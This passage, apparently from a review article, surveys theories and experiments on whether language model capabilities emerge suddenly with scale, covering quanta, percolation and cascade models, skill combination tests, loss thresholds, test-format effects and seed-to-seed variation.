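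*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) combines the two theories using percolation theory, which describes how clusters form when neighbouring points connect at random. With few connections, the points form many separate clusters, and Brill treats each cluster as a subtask. The cluster sizes follow a power law, as the use frequencies of quanta are supposed to. Above a critical density of connections, one structure dominates the data, and a network improves by approximating it more finely, as Sharma and Kaplan propose. Both cases lead to power-law scaling. Brill tested the theory on artificial datasets generated from percolation simulations, so it remains unclear which case better describes natural text.

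### A weaker hypothesis

Michaud's essay also points out that "discreteness" has no formal definition. Because parameters change in small steps, researchers have to choose a cut-off for when a skill counts as learned. In their parity experiments, for example, Minniti and colleagues count a skill as learned once a measure of it stays above 0.8 for five evaluations in a row. A cut-off like that can assign a learning time to any skill, including one that develops slowly.

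A weak quanta hypothesis could keep the separate skills and their power-law frequencies without requiring each skill to appear suddenly. The scaling law for data would survive. Suppose that after *D* tokens, the share of a skill still to be learned is *f*(*Dp*), where *p* is its use frequency and *f* is any function that falls quickly enough towards zero. Adding up the missing shares gives

excess loss ∝ Σ *p*ₖ *f*(*Dp*ₖ) ∝ *D*^−α/(α+1),

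which is the same power law as before. The shape of *f* changes only the constant in front. It could be a step, in which case each skill arrives all at once, or a gentle slope.

This version fits the gradual token curves more easily, but it no longer predicts jumps. A skill ten times rarer would still need ten times the data, but it could arrive over a 1.1-fold increase in data or a hundredfold one, depending on *f*, which researchers would have to measure separately. Another way to weaken the theory is to claim that only some skills are discrete. Forecasters would then need to know in advance whether a dangerous capability depends on discrete skills.

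## Does combining skills produce jumps?

Depending on how skills combine, a capability that requires many of them might appear suddenly even if each skill improves gradually, or improve gradually even if each skill appears suddenly.

### Twice as many skills with each scale-up

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) starts from a graph that links skills to pieces of text, each between a paragraph and a few pages long. Each piece is linked to the *k* skills needed to understand it, which are drawn at random from a long list. The theory does not require identifying the skills.

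Multiple-choice questions test whether a model understands each piece of text. In one example, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the question is who feared violence. Answering it requires knowledge of pronouns, causes and demonstrations. A model's competence at a skill is the share of pieces requiring that skill whose questions it answers correctly.

The main assumption is that the average error on these questions closely follows the model's excess loss. Under the original Chinchilla law, increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the excess loss, so it should also roughly halve the average error.

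That does not show which skills improve, because the remaining errors could all involve the same skills. Arora and Goyal use random graph theory to put a limit on how concentrated the errors can be. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of the pieces and each piece requires eight skills. By their theorem, at least 80% of skills then have an error rate of 31% or less. If each piece requires 16 skills, the limit falls to 24%, so the guarantee is stronger for text that mixes more skills.

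The result about combinations comes from joining pieces of text in pairs and counting a pair as wrong if the model makes a mistake on either piece. If the error rate on single pieces halves, the share of wrong pairs is about the same as the share of wrong single pieces was before. Each joined pair requires 2*k* skills, which amount to *k* random pairs of skills, so the theorem now guarantees the same competence at pairs of skills as it previously guaranteed at single skills. Each further tenfold scale-up doubles the number of skills that a model can combine at that level, to four and then eight. The model can't have seen most combinations of eight in training, since 10,000 skills give about 10³² ordered lists of eight.

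Arora and Goyal call this "slow emergence". It is slower than "tenfold" suggests, because increasing both parameters and data tenfold takes 100 times the compute. At Epoch AI's estimate of compute growth, the number of skills would double about every three years, or about every two and a half with the corrected Chinchilla exponents.

The theory still allows jumps. It guarantees only a minimum level of competence, and actual competence could jump while that minimum rose slowly. The guarantee also leaves out some skills, up to a fifth of them in the example above. Arora and Goyal also say they cannot predict how fast the loss falls within a specialised subject, where many rare skills would be.

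### Tests of combination

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) designed the *Skill-Mix* test partly to check this theory. It picks *k* skills at random from a list of 101, such as metaphor or modus ponens (an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q"), and a topic such as sewing. The model must write at most *k* − 1 sentences on the topic that illustrate all the skills. For full marks, the answer must also make sense, stay on topic and keep to the length limit. In the results below, GPT-4 graded the answers.

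| Model | Full marks, 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | Average share of skills shown when asked for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5% | 0% | 0% | not tested | 23% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 22% | 5% | 2% | not tested | 45% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 88% |

The three LLaMA-2 models had the same training data, so they give the cleanest comparison across sizes. Their scores on two skills rise with size and show no sign of a threshold. GPT-4 scores far higher than GPT-3.5, but those two models differ in more than scale.

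The last column shows how much the scoring rule matters. When asked for four skills, GPT-4 did 1.6 times as well as GPT-3.5 by the average share of skills shown and 6.5 times as well by full marks. Multiplying the success rates for individual skills explains much of this difference. If each skill succeeded independently at the average rate, GPT-3.5 would show all four in 9% of answers and GPT-4 in 60%. The measured figures were 13% and 55%. For five skills, the same calculation gives 3% for GPT-3.5, but Yu and colleagues measured 16%, so its failures tended to occur in the same answers.

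The scores also depend on the choice of skills and the grading rules. GPT-4's score on combinations of five skills fell from 36% to 12% when Yu and colleagues removed the most common skills and gave no credit for answers that named the skill.

Training on combinations can raise these scores without an increase in scale. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2 13B (trained it further) on about 14,000 short texts that GPT-4 had written to illustrate one, two or three skills. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones, but the model also got better at combining skills of other kinds, such as logic and common sense. Its success rate on these rose from 4% to 37% when combining three skills, and from 1% to 9% when combining four.

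Training on only the one-skill texts raised success on single skills from 46% to 87%, but success on three at once barely changed, from 4% to 5%. If the three skills had each worked independently 87% of the time, the model would have succeeded on all three 66% of the time, so it had learned the individual skills without learning to combine them.

Later experiments with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, show a similar contrast. *OMEGA* (2025) took pairs of mathematical skills and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each skill separately. The model did well on each skill but much less well on problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead trained models on pairs of problems chained together, so that the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, accuracy after this training was 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and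 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one, compared with 40% and 58% after reinforcement learning on ordinary problems.

Learning the component skills still matters. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a small model scored 37% on a zero-shot test of combining skills when it learned the basic skills first and then practised combining them by reinforcement learning, compared with 10% when it was trained directly on worked examples of the combined task. Models don't always need practice at combining skills. In *Skill Neologisms* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned two kinds of logical argument separately, each attached to a new token, and could then use both in one text with high accuracy, though the test covered only one pair of skills and 50 requests.

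A task's difficulty depends on how the skills it requires are arranged, as well as how many there are. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Models mastered solutions that split the work evenly between sub-problems before they mastered those that formed one long chain. A forecast based only on the number of skills would miss this difference in difficulty.

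Models also tend to learn component skills before their combinations in ordinary pretraining. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Some tasks combined others, such as changing "run" to "running" and then putting it in capitals. Most of these combined tasks emerged after their parts, and different models learned the full set of tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. But learning the parts did not guarantee learning the combination, and scores on many combinations that involved spelling a word backwards stayed near zero throughout training. The study focused on the order of learning, and its checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, so it provides little evidence about how sudden each gain was.

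### When reliability multiplies

Suppose that a task has 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and that success at one step does not affect the others. If a model gets each step right with probability *s*, it completes the task with probability *s*³².

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 98% turns a task that nearly always fails into one that succeeds about half the time. This is the same arithmetic as in the scoring objection, with steps in place of tokens.

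The rise need not be quick, though. Going from 90% to 98% accuracy per step means making a fifth as many errors. If errors per step fell at the same rate as Arora and Goyal's excess loss, that would take roughly 40,000 times as much compute, or six to seven years of growth at Epoch AI's estimated rate. Better data and training methods could shorten that time considerably. Like longer answers, additional steps delay the rise without making it narrower.

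Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, observed a sharper case. They trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to draw circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training images covered four of the eight combinations. A small blue triangle was the hardest test because it differed from every training combination in at least two properties.

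The models got shape and size roughly right by the fourth pass through the data, but they kept drawing in red, the most common colour. They didn't learn to draw small blue triangles until around the fortieth pass. The average of the shape, size and colour accuracies rose smoothly, but their product stayed low because colour accuracy was low, and then rose suddenly.

They also give a simple model of the process. Suppose that a capability needs *n* abilities and that a network has a probability *p* of learning each one at every time step. The chance that it has all of them after *t* steps is

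P = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*.

When *p* is small, training time must increase by a factor of 22 for P to rise from 10% to 90% if the capability requires one ability, 2.9 if it requires ten, and 1.8 if it requires a hundred. But P is a probability across many training runs, and in any single run the capability appears in one step, when the network learns the last ability. The average curve therefore looks more gradual than the change in each network.

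The wait for a capability grows slowly with the number of abilities it requires. Going from ten abilities to a hundred makes the time until half the runs have the capability only 1.8 times as long, because the network learns the abilities in parallel. This result assumes that the abilities are independent and equally hard to learn, which real skills are not. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models. When they repeated the experiment on photographs of faces, the order of learning only partly matched.

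### One missing skill

The two scoring rules in the drawing experiment show when combination produces a true jump. Let *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ be a model's reliability at ten skills, each between 0 and 1. An averaging task scores

A = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀)/10.

A conjunctive task, which succeeds only if every skill works, scores

C = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*₁₀.

If a model has nine skills perfectly but lacks the tenth, A is 0.9 and C is 0. Learning the tenth skill raises A slightly, to 1.0, but raises C from 0 to 1, so the model gains a whole capability on the second task.

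Even on a conjunctive task, C jumps like this only if the model suddenly learns the last missing skill and the other skills are already reliable. If five skills are missing, learning one of them raises A from 0.5 to 0.6 but leaves C at 0. If the other nine skills each work 90% of the time, C reaches only 0.39 when the model learns the tenth. When the other nine are perfect, C equals *s*₁₀, so if the tenth skill develops gradually over a hundredfold increase in data, C rises just as gradually.

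This changes what the quanta model predicts for a capability that depends on several quanta. An averaging task still improves gradually if its quanta have widely spread use frequencies, but on a conjunctive task the rarest quantum alone determines when the capability appears and how sharply. A forecaster would then need to know only which skill is rarest and how often it is used.

Many real tasks lie between the two extremes. If there are two ways to get past an obstacle, a model that lacks the skill for one can use the other, so no single skill is decisive. The last missing skill may be the ability to combine the others, as with the LLaMA-2 model that mastered individual skills but failed to combine three. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) identifies a specific form of this problem, in which a model given examples of each basic skill has to recognise which skill each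 step needs.

Testing skills separately would give some warning, because it would distinguish a model with nine of ten skills from a model with none, but it would not show how long learning the tenth would take.

### Skills that join up

Percolation theory, which Brill applied to the structure of training data, leads to a threshold even when no single skill is decisive. If links are added between random pairs of points in a set of a thousand, a single large cluster appears and begins to absorb the smaller ones once each point has more than one link on average, which takes about 500 links. In Zhao's general account for neural networks, the points are regularities that a model has learned, the links join regularities that fit together, and a capability appears when the regularities it needs belong to one large cluster.

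*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on small transformers trained on an artificial language. The language had 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes, and a noun could take only properties from its own class. Each model saw only some of the valid pairs, so it had to infer the rest. For example, a model that has read about men walking, stoic men and lawyers walking can infer that a lawyer may be stoic, because a chain of known pairs connects "lawyer" to "stoic".

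Training went through three phases:

- **Grammar.** The models learned to write grammatical sentences within about 100 steps.
- **Verbs.** At about 1,000 steps, their accuracy at matching subjects, verbs and objects went from almost zero to almost perfect. Soon afterwards they suddenly improved at putting scrambled sentences in order.
- **Descriptions.** Accuracy at matching nouns with descriptive properties stayed just above 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes. After roughly 10,000 steps it began to climb, and it reached 30–35%. By the researchers' estimate, memorising pairs could have given 20% at best when the climb began.

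The percolation model describes the third phase. For *E* nouns and *K* properties, a large cluster forms after the model has been trained on about √(*EK*) different pairs. In a class with 90 nouns and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs. Above the threshold the cluster grows steadily from zero, so the theory predicts a kink in the learning curve. This matches the experiment, where accuracy began to climb at a definite point but did not jump. The theory does not cover the much sharper change in the second phase.

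Lubana and colleagues tested the theory's prediction that with four times as many descriptive properties, performance should start to climb after twice as much training. The prediction held for matching nouns with properties. On unscrambling descriptive sentences, however, the delay was eightfold, and close to 16-fold when they doubled the number of nouns. They have no explanation for this. The theory therefore worked for the structure it was built to describe, but failed on a task that combines that structure with other skills. It also predicts only how the threshold moves when the language changes, so forecasting the threshold in one language requires first observing it in another.

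Structured data doesn't always lead to a threshold of this kind. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) studied data built from rules at several levels, the way letters form words and words form sentences. The models learned the lower levels first and needed more data for each higher one. In models trained on ordinary text and photographs, the output was coherent over progressively larger stretches as training continued.

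### A cascade of learning

A different mechanism can produce a true discontinuity in how much a model learns. In *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024), a learner can pick up a new skill only from a text in which it already knows every other skill. Each skill it learns leaves some other texts with only one unfamiliar skill, which it can then learn too. With enough texts, this sets off a cascade. Engineers use the same mathematics to predict when an error-correcting code can recover a damaged message.

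If each text uses *c* skills on average and there are *R* texts per skill, the share of skills still unlearned at the end, *q*, satisfies

*q* = exp(−*cR* e^(−*cq*)).

According to the equation, with five skills per text, a learner with 2.4 texts per skill learns about 18% of the skills, while one with 2.5 texts per skill, or 4% more data, learns almost all of them. The threshold is about 1 text per skill when each text has three skills, and about 1.5 when each has four. With only one skill per text, errors don't fall suddenly, because the learner can learn from many of the texts straight away.

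The threshold comes from the rule that a learner gains nothing from a text with more than one unfamiliar skill. If the learner can handle two unfamiliar skills at once, the threshold for five skills per text drops from about 2.5 to 0.6. Networks trained by gradient descent don't follow such a strict rule. Liao and colleagues also assume that all skills are equally common. In ordinary text, a learner could not acquire the rarest skills until enough texts used them, so it could not acquire all the skills in the same cascade.

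In an extension of the theory, specialised skills require basic ones, so there are two thresholds, one for basic texts and one for specialised texts. Below the threshold for basic texts, the learner gains almost nothing from specialised texts, however many there are. A developer who added specialised data to a weak model and saw no effect could wrongly conclude that the data was harmless.

### A threshold in compute

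Nayak and Varshney (2024) combine the two mechanisms in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* to derive a threshold in compute. A model learns concepts from texts by the cascade, and the number it can hold is proportional to its parameter count. Concepts support skills at several levels, and advanced skills require simpler ones. Two skills are linked once they have occurred together often enough in training. More compute allows for more concepts and more text, which increases the number of links.

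Their crucial assumption is that combining skills is transitive, meaning that if a model has learned to combine skill 1 with skill 2, and skill 2 with skill 3, it can combine 1 with 3. The model then succeeds at a task if all the skills the task needs are in the large cluster. If the cluster contains a share γ of the skills at that level, the probability of success at a task that needs *m* of them is at least γ^*m*. Here are the values for a task that needs five skills.

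| Average links per skill | Share of skills in the large cluster | Minimum chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |
| 4 | 98% | 90% |

The chance of success rises from 10% to 90% as the number of links grows 2.5-fold. The rise would be nearly as steep without transitivity. Suppose there are 1,000 skills and a model can combine five of them only if it has seen all ten pairs among them. The same rise would then take a 2.9-fold increase in text, but the model would need about a thousand times as much text to get there. Transitivity explains how a model could combine skills after seeing only a tiny share of the possible pairs.

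The rise becomes steeper when two skills must occur together many times before they are linked, just as a quantum that needs many examples has a sharper threshold in the amount of data. It also becomes steeper when each level depends on the one below. Nayak and Varshney calculate that when both conditions hold, accuracy on a task whose skills are all at one level rises in an almost vertical step as model size increases.

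If a task draws on skills whose levels are spread around a single average, the steps combine into a smooth rise in accuracy. If the levels fall into separate groups, accuracy rises, levels off and rises again. A plateau may therefore precede another gain rather than mark a limit. But because the theory allows a single step, a smooth curve or several steps, it can fit almost any result unless researchers determine the skill levels beforehand.

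Nayak and Varshney did not test these curves on real tasks. They compared their model with the Chinchilla results on how to divide compute between parameters and data, using 200,000 parameters per concept and texts of 800,000 tokens each. The compute at which a capability appears would depend on such numbers, on the number of skills, and on how often they must occur together. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds a limit on the number of reasoning steps a model may take when it answers. All the skills must be in the large cluster, and the model must find and use them within that limit, so the same trained model could fail with a low limit and succeed with a higher one.

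The evidence for transitivity is mixed. Transitivity fits the results of the artificial-language experiment for nouns and properties, and it fits the model that combined two logical arguments after learning them separately. But the failures of models trained on single skills count against it as a general rule. Arora and Goyal do not need to assume transitivity, because they infer competence at combinations from the falling loss. Nayak and Varshney point out that Arora and Goyal's account has no phase transition.

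## Do abilities appear once pretraining loss falls below a threshold?

Nayak and Varshney derived a threshold in compute, but compute is an imperfect guide to how much a model has learned. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model was trained with less compute than GPT-3 but did better on exam questions, because it had more training text and better filtering. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore looked for thresholds in pretraining loss. Wei and colleagues had already plotted exam scores against perplexity (the exponential of the loss), as well as compute and parameters, but they did not base a theory on perplexity.

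### Equal loss, equal scores

Du and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The models had nearly the same design, and all were trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text with the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). The researchers tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on 12 benchmarks, six in English and six in Chinese. These covered general knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension, pronouns, exam questions and mathematical word problems.

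On each benchmark, the three models' scores fell on a single curve when plotted against loss, but mostly on different curves when plotted against compute. So a small model late in training and a large one early in training did equally well if their losses were equal.

A checkpoint from the middle of a run differs slightly from a finished model, because developers lower the learning rate towards the end. Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 more models to completion, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. On each benchmark, these models also fell largely on one curve. Published results for LLaMA and Pythia mostly agreed, although the largest LLaMA model did worse than smaller ones at the same loss during the first tenth of its training.

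The quanta model gives a possible reason. If every network learns the same skills in the same order, its loss indicates roughly how many it has learned, whatever its size.

### A threshold at 2.2

On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, which means a model typically gives the correct token a probability of 11%. Those four were MMLU (four-option exam questions in 57 subjects), a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, GSM8K (school-level mathematical word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Three BIG-Bench tasks from the 2022 reports of emergence also had clear turning points.

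To answer the scoring objection, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability of the correct option rose above chance at the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, started to improve (fall) before the threshold, but they argue that this was not real progress. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each of the four options 25% scores 0.75, although neither has learned anything about the questions. Only scores below 0.75 are better than guessing, and the models reached those only once their loss fell below the threshold.

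There is weaker evidence for the threshold than for the claim that models with equal loss get equal scores. The 28 smaller models all stayed close to chance on the four benchmarks. The largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and the threshold couldn't be tested on LLaMA because its developers had not published its scores over the course of training. The claim that models of different sizes share a threshold therefore depends on three training runs, all on the same collection of text.

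### From a loss to a model size

Du and colleagues redefine emergence to match these results: an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. If *L* is the loss, η is the threshold and a score of 0 means chance, then

score = *f*(*L*) if *L* < η, and 0 otherwise,

where *f* rises as the loss falls. For a fixed amount of training data, the loss depends on the number of parameters *N* as

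*L*(*N*) = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α,

where *N*₀ and α are positive constants and *L*∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach with that data. Setting the loss equal to η gives the smallest model that can have the ability:

*N** = *N*₀ (η − *L*∞)^(−1/α).

In this way, a threshold in loss could produce the thresholds in size that Wei and colleagues reported. The formula is very sensitive when η is close to *L*∞. In the revised Chinchilla formula, for example, *L*∞ is about 1.90 with a trillion training tokens, which gives the following sizes.

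| Threshold in loss | Parameters needed with a trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1.7 billion |
| 2.1 | 5.6 billion |
| 2.0 | 44 billion |
| 1.95 | 370 billion |
| Below 1.90 | No size is enough without more data |

These sizes show that a small error in the threshold can become a large error in the forecast. They are not the sizes needed for MMLU, because the Chinchilla models were trained on different text.

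### A late start, then a gradual rise

The definition doesn't determine whether a score jumps at the threshold. The score jumps if *f* is already well above zero just below η, but the curve has only a kink if *f* starts from zero. Du and colleagues report that performance "gradually climbs" after the threshold, so their results describe a kink, though the start of the rise may still be a surprise.

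Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, fitted the same type of curve to the MMLU and GSM8K scores of 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. On this curve, scores stay at chance up to some amount of compute, then rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. With an adjustment for newer models, the curve explained more than 90% of the variation in scores.

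After a kink, a skill can take a long time to reach its full level. Suppose a skill rises linearly from zero at a loss of 2.2 to its full level at 2.0, and developers always split compute optimally between parameters and data. Under the revised Chinchilla formula, the rise from 10% to 90% then takes a 27-fold increase in compute, or about two years at the rate of compute growth that Epoch AI estimates. A developer who tests at every fourfold increase would see at least two intermediate scores, but the skill could still go from zero in the last test before the threshold to about 40% of its full level in the next.

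### Recall at a fixed loss

In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) found a sharper change at a nearly fixed loss. They trained small transformers on an artificial task with sequences of points, each with its own fixed rule for getting from one point to the next. Each training example mixes pieces of several sequences, with a label in front of each piece. When a label comes up again, the network has to continue that sequence from where it stopped. The labels change from example to example, so memorising them doesn't help.

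The error on the first point after a repeated label stayed high for a long time and then fell steeply. Larger networks reached this transition after fewer training examples, but networks of all four sizes reached it when their average error on new data was about 0.065 (a squared error, so not comparable with 2.2). In one comparison, the smallest network made the transition at an error about 0.02 higher than the others. The networks began predicting the second point after the label well at an average error slightly above 0.1, so the two skills had different thresholds.

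Daniels and colleagues conclude that their results broadly match those of Du and colleagues. But the average error in this task partly measures how well the model continues old sequences, so we should expect some link between that ability and the error. Exam questions make up very little of ordinary text, so a link between MMLU scores and pretraining loss is more surprising and harder to rely on.

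### Finding the threshold in advance

Du and colleagues found the loss threshold of 2.2 by looking at curves from models that had already passed it. They suggest that four of the benchmarks have a threshold because they are harder than the other eight, but difficulty alone doesn't predict the loss at which a threshold will fall. They also warn that larger models may not show any new turning points.

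The theory also doesn't give frontier developers a way to preview a large model's abilities with less compute. If ability depends only on loss, a small model trained long enough to match a large model's loss would show the same abilities. But it would need more compute than a large model with the optimal balance of parameters and data, which by definition reaches a given loss with the least compute. Fine-tuning weaker models on the task itself might avoid this problem, and *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) tried it on MMLU and GSM8K.

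### The text behind the loss

Du and colleagues acknowledge that losses are not comparable between models trained on different text or with different tokenizers. Differences in tokenizers are easier to correct for. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model that uses them has a higher loss per token even if it is just as good. Researchers can therefore divide the total loss by the number of bytes of text instead of the number of tokens.

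*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared models' loss on general text with their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. Changing the model's size, context length, optimiser settings or tokenizer hardly affected the relationship between the two losses. Replacing a transformer with Mamba, a design that doesn't use attention, also made little difference.

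Models with the same loss on general text could differ greatly on MMLU questions, depending on their training text. Two of the study's Llama models, each with 417 million parameters, had the same average loss of 3.58 on five collections of general text. The one trained on educational web pages had a loss of 2.24 on the correct answers to MMLU questions, while the one trained on C4, a broader web collection, had a loss of 5.33.

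These results support the claim that equal loss means equal ability when the training text is the same, but they do not test whether abilities appear below a threshold. A model's loss on correct answers can fall without its accuracy improving, because it may also assign more probability to the wrong answers. One Mamba model, for example, never beat chance on a set of science questions, although its loss on the correct answers fell along the usual curve.

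Du and colleagues propose comparing models by their loss on a shared public text. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that the result then depends on which text researchers choose. They compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using a benchmark of questions about conversations. The RedPajama models did better than C4 models with the same loss on C4, but worse than C4 models with the same loss on computer code.

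### Learning the format of the test

Some apparent thresholds may come from models learning the test format. MMLU questions list four options to be answered by letter, a format that is rare in ordinary text, and small models tend to pick A. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored each option by the probability the model assigned to its text rather than its letter, MMLU scores rose more smoothly with compute.

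They also fine-tuned older models on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. Before fine-tuning, MMLU scores began to rise at about 10²² FLOP of pretraining compute, roughly the scale of Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 64,000 questions, they began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the scale of Pythia with 410 million. The revised Chinchilla formula gives a loss difference of about 0.3 between models of those two sizes trained on the same text, so a little fine-tuning can change the threshold substantially. Fine-tuning on mathematical problems had a similar effect on GSM8K, which isn't a multiple-choice test.

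MMLU's format affects where the threshold lies, but it can't be the whole explanation. The reading-comprehension benchmark that Du and colleagues used has almost the same format, yet their models improved on it from the start. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that the sharp rise on MMLU remained when they used the Brier score.

A model can become able to use the same knowledge at very different points in training, depending on the prompt format. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested one model's recall of facts throughout training. The model could complete sentences about them by step 70,000, answer open questions by step 85,000 and answer multiple-choice questions by step 99,000. It couldn't handle a negated form of multiple choice until step 868,000.

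Daniels and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model on translation from English to Spanish. With two examples labelled only "X" and "Y", the model's ability to start a translation appeared abruptly, at around step 50,000. It did much better at starting translations when the labels were "English" and "Spanish", so it could translate before it could infer the task from the examples.

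### Models that break the rule

Many current models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small networks (experts) and uses only a few for each token. Du and colleagues did not test this design. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained a range of such models, with 8 to 256 experts per layer, on the same 125 billion tokens.

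In mixture-of-experts models, adding experts without using more of them per token steadily lowered the pretraining loss. Scores on general knowledge and common sense rose as the loss fell. Scores on GSM8K improved up to a point and then sometimes got worse, even though the loss kept falling. Among models with equal loss, those that used more experts per token were better at reasoning, and reinforcement learning did not remove the difference.

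This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that equal loss means equal ability, because the training text was the same and GSM8K is one of the four benchmarks that had a threshold. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that loss and error were closely related for such models on most tasks, but on some tasks the models that used a smaller share of their experts gained less from a lower loss.

Pretraining loss can also fail to predict a model's ability after further training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of a one-billion-parameter model pretrained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning (training to follow requests), the version pretrained on more tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks.

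Pretraining loss can still predict performance after further training if that training is the same for every model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning compute, pretraining loss predicted puzzle performance well. But two models with equal pretraining loss could still end up very different if their developers train them differently afterwards.

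### How well loss predicts ability

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found that loss could predict a model's average score across many tasks, but left individual tasks to future work. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from that study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or rose suddenly.

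That figure is not a failure rate for the threshold theory, because the theory allows a sudden rise at a certain loss. Lourie and colleagues accept that models with equal loss tend to perform alike, but they dispute that anyone can extrapolate a task's curve from weaker models. The curves also changed with the experimental set-up. On a common-sense benchmark, scores rose and fell as loss improved in one study but followed a clean trend in another. The two studies used the same training text but differed in details such as the number of answer options.

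By 2026, some researchers were relying on the connection between loss and ability. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call it the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and use it to choose between model designs by their loss alone. They apply it only to models trained on the same data. The results for mixtures of experts suggest that it should also be limited to models with similar architectures.

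Within those limits, equal loss is a good sign of similar ability, but there is much less support for a shared loss threshold of 2.2. Successive model releases often fall outside the limits because they differ in more than scale. Chance may also matter. Zhao and colleagues found that MMLU scores formed separate clusters across random seeds, while pretraining losses formed only one.

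## Is the scale of a jump fixed or a matter of chance?

Most of the theories so far give each skill a definite threshold in data, parameters or loss. Zhao, Qin and colleagues instead argue in *Distributional Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised in 2026 as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*) that each training run either learns such a skill or doesn't, and that greater scale gradually changes the odds. If so, a jump between two models may be partly due to chance.

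### Hundreds of runs of one model

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on two tasks and tested them on problems longer than those in training. In the counting task, a model given 5 and 9 must write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. Models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60. In the addition task, they trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At each model size, the researchers trained 250 models to count and 200 to add, changing only the random seed.

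At many sizes, the addition scores formed two clusters, one low and one high, with few runs in between. As size increased, the most common score jumped from the low cluster to the high one. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs both rose more gradually.

The split explains why a plot with one model per size can take almost any shape. On the counting task, the models trained with seed 93 showed a sudden jump across sizes, while those trained with seed 205 improved almost in a straight line. The same seed produces unrelated starting weights at different sizes, so each point on the plot is a separate random draw. The curve jumps when one draw comes from the low cluster and the next from the high one.

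To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the clusters, the researchers took the highest token loss in each answer and averaged these values over the test. They used the highest loss because errors were rare, and averaging over all tokens would have hidden them. The two clusters remained, though the failed runs were more spread out on the counting task.

The models trained on a steady supply of random examples, yet some runs of the same size succeeded and others failed. The quanta model does not predict this result, because it includes chance only in how many examples of a skill the data contains.

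### Where success becomes possible

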